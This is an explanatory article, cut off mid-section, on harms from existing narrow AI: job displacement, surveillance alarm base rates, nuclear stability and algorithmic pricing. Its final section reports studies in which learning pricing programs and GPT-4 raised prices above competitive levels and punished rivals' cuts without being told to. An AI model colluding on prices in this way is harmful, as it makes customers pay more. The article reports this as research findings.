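# Strategic risks from existing narrow AI: economic disruption, surveillance, repression and nuclear stability

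## What narrow AI is and how a limited system can carry a large risk

Narrow artificial intelligence is software for one kind of task, such as matching faces, setting prices or spotting vehicles in satellite photographs. Companies and governments already use it widely. Since about 2017, some researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies make decisions about AI, have argued that such software could do national or even global damage. It could put very large numbers of people out of work, let states watch whole populations, help rulers crush opposition, and weaken the deterrence that discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another. None of these harms requires AI that is smarter than people. It is much less clear whether they could amount to a catastrophe, and most of the evidence comes from economics, political science and strategic studies rather than computer science.

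### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with something like the breadth of a human mind. It grades the range of tasks a system can do separately from how well it does them, two things people often confuse. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The top grade for performance is superhuman, which means better than every human being.

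A system can score high on performance and very low on breadth. The chess program Stockfish beats every living player but can do nothing else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which extends the same scheme, classifies Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, along with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. "Superhuman AI" on its own means a system that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work.

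The line between narrow and general AI is blurry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), think it is a mistake to treat generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. One classification counts AlphaFold as narrow, for example, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) puts a later version, AlphaFold 3, among the general-purpose systems, because researchers can adapt its model of molecular structure to other jobs, such as predicting where small molecules will bind.

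Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, are easier to classify. As of December 2026, the leading ones are plainly general-purpose, because the same model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Bengio and colleagues class them that way, and so does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants. The Consensus gives the self-driving car as its example of a narrow system.

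"Narrow AI" is used here as a slightly inaccurate label for systems that can be dangerous without superhuman general ability. A program that sorts intercepted letters for the secret police is dangerous even if it works no better than an inattentive clerk, whereas a program that outwits every government on Earth is dangerous only because it has superhuman general ability. The label fits chatbots poorly, but it includes language models already in use because much of what they could do to labour markets or censorship depends only on their being cheap and fast.

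### Catastrophe and risk factors

A large risk here means a catastrophic or existential one. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a very large share of a country's population, or of the world's. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a tyranny that never ends. A government that killed nobody could therefore cause an existential catastrophe if it ruled the whole world and no one could ever remove it. This is one reason the literature on these risks discusses surveillance as well as pandemics and nuclear weapons.

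Ord also uses the term "risk factor" for something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely, or makes humanity worse at responding to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war might leave most people alive, but it could push the combatants towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and give them reason to fund the invention of worse ones. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, gave a further reason to single out these wars in a 2017 talk in Boston. He pointed out that the two world wars account for most of the deaths in the record of human violence, and that if one extends the curve to larger wars, most of the expected harm from war lies in those that would kill a billion people or more. Nobody has data on wars of that size. Dafoe offered the numbers as an aid to thinking, and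 they should be read only as that.

In a later essay, *AI governance*, Dafoe (2020) compared risk factors to smoking, arguing that someone who wants fewer deaths from cancer may do more good by reducing smoking than by paying for chemotherapy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to present-day AI, with a graph of causal links from its known effects to the recognised sources of existential risk. But anything that raises existential risk, however slightly, counts as a risk factor, so calling AI one is not very informative until someone can say how much it raises the risk.

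### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk usually divide it into accidents and misuse, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an essay for the national-security site Lawfare. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. In both cases, analysts look at the last step before the harm and ask whose carelessness or malice was to blame.

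Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this missed a great deal. Technology can also do harm by changing people's incentives, even when it works properly and no one means harm. They called this structural risk, and their example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one well-known reading this helped to bring on a war that few leaders wanted. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede. A risk is structural, roughly, if changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. In 1914 the trains ran as designed, and replacing one careless minister with a careful one might have changed little.

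Their main example from AI is nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack if it can still retaliate after suffering one. The weapons that would survive to do so, typically missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, are its second-strike force. Counterforce means an attack on the opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to arm, and it depends on counterforce being ineffective. If software for reading satellite images and undersea sensors allowed one side to find most of the other's submarines and mobile missiles, the exposed side would have a reason in a crisis to fire before it lost its weapons, even if it had never wanted a war, and its opponent, anticipating this, would have a reason to strike even earlier.

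Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count AI among the causes of a war that began this way, even if no AI were used in the fighting. They wrote that how plausible the scenario is "remains to be seen".

The three categories overlap a good deal. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a clear case of accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that incentives lie behind many harms that look like purely technical failures. The case also suggests that it is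 more useful to ask how accident, misuse and structure each contributed to an event than to assign the event to one category.

A similar division appears in current work. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they count labour-market effects as systemic. Their report has no separate chapter on state surveillance or nuclear deterrence. They restricted it to new risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, so it largely leaves out older, less advanced systems, however much harm those may do.

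### Where the list of dangers came from

Unemployment, secret policing and missile submarines are not an obvious set. Dafoe did much to put them together, and his talks and papers make it possible to date the grouping fairly closely. In the Boston talk of 2017 he mentioned near-term problems only to set them aside. By the end of that year he had a list. His slides for NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, a workshop held on 8 December 2017 at the large machine-learning conference then known as NIPS, include one headed "Some Extreme Challenges from Near-Term AI". There Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, listed six:

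- mass labour displacement and inequality, "if AI substitutes, rather than complements, labor";
- oligopolies, if AI turns out to be an industry in which the first big firms cannot be caught;
- surveillance and control, which for him ran from sensors and profiling to tailored persuasion and repression with autonomous weapons;
- nuclear stability, threatened by better intelligence for counterforce and by machines that escalate or retaliate on their own;
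- military advantage more generally;
- accidents and other surprises in critical systems that depend on AI.

The slides contain only headings, but Dafoe explained the reasoning in an interview around the same time, published the following May as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He asked listeners to imagine that progress in algorithms and chips stopped while people kept collecting data, installing sensors and buying more computers. He argued that "narrow AI as we see it today" would still make four extreme risks plausible: mass unemployment and inequality, a world economy of national AI champions, surveillance combined with robotic repression, and the exposure of submarines and mobile missiles.

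The argument is neat because it does not depend on forecasts of future machines. But "plausible" is a low bar, and Dafoe did not estimate how likely any of the four was or how bad each might get. The freeze he imagined also never happened. AI in 2026 can do a great deal that AI in 2017 could not, so his thought experiment now describes a minimum case.

Dafoe presented the list at Stanford in January 2018, in a talk published as CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), and attributed most of the same dangers to "existing and soon-to-exist capabilities". By 2019, the version in Dafoe's *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* had grown to twenty entries, including privacy, tax law and clumsy regulation.

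Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the field, names four sources of catastrophic risk, of which "robust totalitarianism" and nuclear war between great powers are relevant here. But Dafoe attributed all four to advanced AI, by which he meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. He went further in his 2020 essay, arguing that superintelligence, a machine with abilities vastly beyond any human's, was a sufficient but not a necessary condition for existential risk from AI. If AI is seen as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, he argued, then even "mundane AI" could shrink labour's share of income, make surveillance and repression cheaper and undermine nuclear stability.

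The dangers in Dafoe's 2020 essay depend on different levels of AI. He wrote that fairly mundane changes in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war, but he tied permanent totalitarianism to processes that advanced AI would set off. He claimed only that mundane systems could make repression cheaper, not that they could make it impossible to overthrow.

Researchers disagree about whether unemployment, surveillance, repression and nuclear instability can become catastrophic without superhuman AI, either directly or by making some other disaster more likely. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two competing hypotheses about existential catastrophe. One is that a very powerful system causes it in a decisive event, and the other is that smaller harms accumulate until societies can no longer recover from a shock.

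### Alarms, thresholds and base rates

Systems that recognize faces, flag dissidents or detect incoming missiles all give a score to each item in a large body of data. The score measures how closely a face resembles the photograph on file, how much a person's messages resemble those of known activists, or how much a heat signature resembles a rocket's. The operator sets a decision threshold, and the system raises an alarm when a score exceeds it.

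Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives, which are alarms about something that is not there. Raising it reduces false positives but produces more false negatives, which are real cases the system misses. If the scores of real cases overlap with those of everything else, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Better engineering can reduce the overlap, but it cannot settle where to put the threshold, because that depends on which error one would rather make.

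How far should anyone believe an alarm? Three numbers determine the answer. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of real cases that set off an alarm. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of everything else that sets one off. And let *b* be the base rate, which is how common real cases are in the population under search. Real cases that trigger an alarm then make up *s·b* of the population, and false alarms make up *f·(1 − b)*, so

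share of alarms that are true = *s·b* / (*s·b* + *f·(1 − b)*)

A police system with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when very few people are wanted. Suppose the police want 10 people in a city of 1,000,000, and their system detects 99% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If it scans the whole city, it will flag about 10 wanted people and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

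False alarms outnumber true ones even when the system works properly, because there are about 100,000 innocent people for every wanted one and even a tiny error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the city had 1,000 wanted people, about half of the same system's alarms would be true. If the police used it only on a group in which one person in ten was wanted, 99% would be. A vendor who advertises "99% accuracy" therefore tells a buyer almost nothing about how likely an alarm is to be correct.

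Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more wanted people. Suppose that a stricter setting cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold and lowered the detection rate to 70%. The city would then get about 7 true alarms and 10 false ones, and miss 3 wanted people. A second check can do better. If every flagged person went through another test with the original error rates, and the two tests erred independently, about 91% of those flagged twice would be wanted. Independence is hard to achieve, however. A man who looks like a fugitive in one photograph will probably look like him in the next, and an officer who trusts the machine is unlikely to check its matches independently.

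The arithmetic doesn't measure how much harm a false alarm does or who suffers it. A police force in a country with working courts has to answer for the people it stops by mistake. A government hunting dissidents may mind much less, since its errors mostly harm innocent people, and it can set the threshold low.

In missile warning, the base rate is the chance that an attack is under way when the alarm sounds. On an ordinary day that chance is minute. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. The base rate rises during a crisis, so the same signal deserves more belief then. Leaders are also readiest to act on a warning during a crisis, with perhaps minutes to decide and no way to undo a mistake.

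## How automating tasks affects jobs, wages and politics

The first near-term danger on Dafoe's 2017 list was mass labour displacement, which would require AI to substitute for labour rather than merely complement it. Economists usually analyse whether this will happen by starting with tasks rather than jobs.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

An accountant enters invoices, checks them, chases late payers and explains the results to clients. Software may take over the first task but not the last. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) model the whole economy as a set of such tasks. When machines take over tasks, they displace workers, and labour's share of income falls. Production also gets cheaper, so output grows and employers want more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Over time, firms also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, which Acemoglu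 and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

The average wage is labour's slice of output divided among the workers:

average wage = labour's share of income × total output / number of workers

Wages can therefore fall while the economy grows. Suppose an economy has ten tasks on which buyers spend equal amounts. People do six of them and machines do four, and 100 workers help to produce output worth $10 million a year. Labour gets 60% of that, or $60,000 per worker. If machines take over one more task, labour's share drops to 50%. Each worker then gets $52,500 if output rises by 5%, which is one eighth less than before, and $65,000 if it rises by 30%. Output has to rise by 20% to keep the wage at $60,000, because 50% of $12 million equals 60% of $10 million. If output rises by only 5% but a new task for people replaces one of the machines' tasks, labour's share returns to 60% and each worker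 gets $63,000.

Automation that saves little money is therefore the worst kind for workers. A machine that does a task at a tenth of the old cost frees a lot of money for other spending, but one that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces still displaces that person and adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

Their analysis of US industries suggests that the balance had been getting worse for three decades, as displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they estimated that one extra industrial robot per thousand US workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

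In the example above, everyone stays employed and pay falls. In practice, employers seldom cut pay, so when demand for labour weakens, the number of jobs tends to fall first.

### Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain

In 2024 Acemoglu used a task model to estimate what AI would do for the whole economy. The calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* comes down to one multiplication:

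gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

A critical essay, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, traces his inputs. One study had found that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and another suggested that automation would pay for about 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Acemoglu's answer was a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 14%. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

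The multiplication still works, but its inputs are dated. The 20% came from a 2023 study of that year's language models. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built around one task. A company that rents a general language model can try it on a new task for very little money. The models have also improved a great deal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% on a software-engineering benchmark between 2023 and 2024, and a later test in which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) reran Acemoglu's framework with newer estimates, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

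The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating and the average saving were 30%, the gain would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%, more than four times Acemoglu's figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the channels that matter most. That seems right, because savings on today's tasks don't capture what AI would add by speeding up research or creating new products.

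A low estimate should not reassure workers, though, because in the task model automation pushes wages down when it displaces workers but produces only small savings.

### Adoption and employment since ChatGPT

AI can displace workers only in firms that use it or expect to. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that fewer than 6% of large US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023, and only 12% by the third quarter of 2025. Workers report more use than firms do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that put adoption among US workers at close to 50%.

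The US labour market as a whole has not collapsed. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in September 2026, when employers added only 29,000 jobs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale track how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, reasoning that large-scale automation would shrink the occupations most at risk. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they reported that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months. Their update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

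Most of the debate is about young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up, and split them into fifths.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with their less exposed peers. This gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

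The gap has arisen because firms have hired fewer exposed young workers, not because they have dismissed them faster than others. Base pay has hardly changed, as one would expect if employers adjust the number of workers before wages. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Employment of young workers shows no similar pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

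People under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be roughly 1% of the jobs in the sample.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied whether chatbots changed earnings and hours in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official earnings records. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations from accountants to teachers. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The difference in how the two groups' earnings and hours changed was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

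Some Danish workers' tasks did change, however. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. This looks like a small reinstatement effect. Earnings also grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other employed workers, but too few users did so to affect the average.

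### Why the studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots had not cut young workers any more than firms that hadn't. This is evidence against AI as the cause, because if chatbots were replacing junior workers, firms with chatbots should be hiring fewer of them.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters misses two ways AI can reduce hiring. A firm that has not adopted AI may leave junior posts empty because it expects AI to do the work soon. An agency may stop hiring because it has lost business to a rival that uses AI. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and AI systems that can carry out long pieces of work on their own mostly came later. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years but much weaker evidence about 2026.

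Interest rates offer a simpler explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, examined more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They also point out that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring and no layoffs would cut the 22-to-25 group by 25%, because nobody would replace the 22-year-olds. The older groups would stay the same size as younger workers aged into them. Google sells AI, so its economists have an interest in this conclusion, but their argument about ageing is correct.

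Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best reply is that the gap kept widening after interest rates stabilised and then fell. Their estimate also barely changed when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but this adjustment is weaker than it sounds because their measure of sensitivity mainly reflects goods-producing industries and may fit office work badly. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau economist, uses government records that match employees to employers. He reports that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, and he attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy. Interest rates therefore probably explain some of the fall, but not most of it.

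Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because exposed occupations employ many graduates and the pandemic disrupted schooling. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Nobody knows which number is better. The adjustment removes part of AI's effect if graduates are struggling because AI does what degrees teach, but the larger number is too high if they are struggling for other reasons. Remote work raises a similar problem, because the jobs people can do from home are often ones a language model can do too.

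The choice of data matters as much as the adjustments. The ADP sample is mostly larger firms, and its jobs are more exposed than those in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Smaller surveys are too noisy to settle the matter. Using the monthly US household survey, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even after they added people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

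The regional Federal Reserve banks have mostly studied how people move in and out of work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially for young people, because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they lost jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found that job-finding fell more among exposed workers. An earlier Dallas Fed analysis instead attributed young people's difficulty to fewer of them moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. In all three analyses, layoffs are not the main cause.

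Estimates based on long-run trends are the largest but deserve the least weight. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a calculation by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Actual white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the researchers warn that a comparison with the pre-pandemic trend can't separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates or the 2021 hiring spree.

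AI has probably reduced hiring of young people into some office jobs in the United States. The largest plausible estimate of this reduction is several times the smallest, and there is still no good evidence of mass displacement of workers.

### From lost jobs to votes

According to the usual argument, job losses matter to governments and strategists because people who lose work to machines or imports turn to radical parties, which then take greater risks at home and abroad. Most of the evidence that job losses increase support for radical parties comes from studies of robots and Chinese imports, because both shocks are old enough for elections to have followed them.

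Frey, Berger and Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in US labour markets with more exposure to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if that exposure had not grown in the years before the vote. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues concluded in *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election* (2017) that the same three states would have gone to Clinton if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both calculations can be right, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, and in an election that close almost any cause that moved a few votes was decisive. Neither result shows that automation radicalises large numbers of people.

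European estimates are also modest. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) studied regional election results in 15 Western European countries. Regions with one standard deviation more import competition gave radical-right parties one to two percentage points more of the vote, a meaningful difference for parties that were then small. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individual voters in 13 countries and found greater support for the radical right among people whose likely occupations were more open to automation by robots.

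These results may not carry over to office work. Robots and imports hit factory towns, where a plant closure also hurts shops, house prices and tax revenue, while office jobs are spread across large cities with other employers. Until recently, office computers also helped many of the people who used them. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) studied British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that digital investment in an industry benefited its better-educated workers, who became more likely to vote, and to vote for the Conservatives or the party in power. If language models instead harm these workers, a group that has supported the existing order could turn against it.

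Unusually, the first people affected are young graduates who have never been hired, rather than men of fifty who have lost a trade. Young people vote less than their elders, so they have less influence through elections, but they protest more. Campante and Chor (2012) argued in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* that rapid growth in schooling, combined with poor job prospects, helped create the conditions for the Arab uprisings. Tunisia and Egypt were autocracies with far weaker economies than the rich democracies where office AI has spread fastest, so their experience is a reason to watch graduate employment but not a basis for predicting similar uprisings.

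People may also react to what they expect to happen. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites Quinnipiac polls in which the share of Americans who think AI will reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Such widespread worry could affect elections even if those jobs aren't lost.

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examined elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% after financial crises, but found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions. The type of shock seems to matter as much as its depth, and perhaps it also matters whom voters blame. Voters who can name the companies that automated their jobs may react more as they do to a banking crisis than to a downturn with no obvious culprit.

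### How fast and how large the loss would have to be

A rough rule gives a sense of scale. While displacement continues at a steady rate,

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced each year × average years out of work

The same number of lost jobs can be a minor problem or a severe recession, depending on how fast the jobs go and how soon people find others. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace about 9% of workers. If those losses were spread over ten years and each person was out of work for six months, they would add less than half a percentage point to unemployment. Over two years, they would add a little over two points. If displaced people also needed a year to find work, because everyone in their occupation was looking at once, they would add four and a half points.

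Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If unemployment starts at 4.2% and each displaced worker spends a year out of work, reaching 10% would require AI to displace nearly 6% of workers every year, or about 10 million Americans. Reaching 20% would require about 27 million a year. Nothing in the employment data comes near these figures. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects unpleasant disruption over years and probably decades, but not lasting unemployment on the scale of 2009 to 2013. The Federal Reserve findings still give some reason for worry, because longer job searches raise unemployment even when layoffs are flat.

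The rate may not be steady, either. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs finds that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns, Lichtenberg reports. A firm may learn over several good years that it could manage with fewer people, then cut the jobs in one bad quarter. Even if the 2026 figures show little disruption, job losses could therefore jump sharply in the next recession, when governments would already be short of money.

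Rich countries have absorbed very large employment shocks before. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% a century later, a fall of less than half a percentage point a year. In the spring of 2020, US unemployment rose from under 4% to almost 15% in two months. The government paid out huge sums, and unemployment was back below 4% by the end of 2021. But most of those workers had jobs to return to once the pandemic eased, unlike people whose occupation has shrunk.

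Workers received much less support when their jobs did not come back. Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* that Chinese imports cost the US 2 to 2.4 million jobs over 12 years. That is under 2% of the workforce, yet it was enough to shift votes. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found in *The China Syndrome* that extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of the earnings that people in the affected areas lost. Hyman (2018) estimated in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that the main federal programme for workers displaced by trade, which included retraining, raised participants' earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, with the yearly gain fading to nothing by the end.

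Moderate job loss can therefore change who wins a close election if the workers affected are poorly compensated. By that standard, AI could become a strategic problem without causing anything close to mass unemployment. Job loss would probably have to be several times faster than anything in the current data to threaten a stable state directly. Unemployment alone is far from enough to support the larger claim that such economic harms could help bring about a general collapse.

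Governments would struggle to fund support for workers in a faster shock, because they raise much of their revenue from wages and would lose it just as claims for support rose. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. That could work if the gains are large and governments can tax them, but so-so automation would displace the same people while producing very little gain to tax.

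## How pricing and trading algorithms can disturb markets

Software can also harm an economy without replacing workers. A program that sets prices or places trades may serve its owner well and still leave customers or other traders worse off, which makes this a structural risk. Pricing software has probably raised what some German drivers pay for petrol, and in 2010 trading programs helped push US share prices down by several percent within minutes. Neither came close to a national catastrophe. The larger worry is that banks and funds using the same few AI models could all make the same mistake at once.

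### How simple programs learn to charge high prices

Firms that want to keep prices above the competitive level normally have to talk to each other, and competition law forbids them to agree on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs could keep prices high without communicating. They simulated a market with two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

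The programs used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. In each period, a program observes the prices both firms charged in the period before, chooses a price and then observes its own profit. It starts with no knowledge of demand or of how the other program works. Two firms with 15 prices each can produce 225 situations, and for every situation the program stores an estimate of what each of its 15 prices is worth in the long run. That makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After each period it updates just one of them:

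new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next situation)

α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is how much the next period counts relative to this one. Suppose an entry is 5.00, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The program earns 0.30 and reaches a situation whose best entry is 5.20. That experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20, or 5.24, so the entry rises to about 5.04. Because the rule includes the next situation, a price cut that brings in money today can still get a low value if it tends to lead to low prices tomorrow.

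The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to whichever price has the highest value in the table. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, nearly all of which continued until neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

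so that competition scores 0% and perfect collusion 100%. Two firms averaged 85%, three firms 64% and four firms 56%. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of two programs to cut its price for a single period, then let both set their own prices again. The other program responded by cutting its price too, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their original level after five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3–4% on average. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible,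 most of the extra profit disappeared.

This retaliation looks just like a cartel punishing a cheat, but newer work disputes that interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the retaliation and then tested the trained programs with learning switched off. They concluded that the retaliation deters only a price cut that no profit-maximising firm would choose, and that prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable. The distinction matters much more to a regulator who wants to detect collusion by looking for punishment than to customers, who pay the high price either way.

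A bigger doubt is whether any of this would happen in a real market, because the programs learn slowly. At typical settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, or eight years if a firm changes its price every five minutes. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more modern learning method could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. In 36% of his simulations, the programs also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Firms could do some of the training in advance, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

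Whether prices end up above the competitive level also depends on the algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. Programs that also estimate what they would have earned at prices they didn't choose tend to price competitively, according to research summarised in *Learning to Charge More* (2025). But a firm no longer needs to train a pricing program. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. It reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and small changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high they went.

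### Petrol stations and rents

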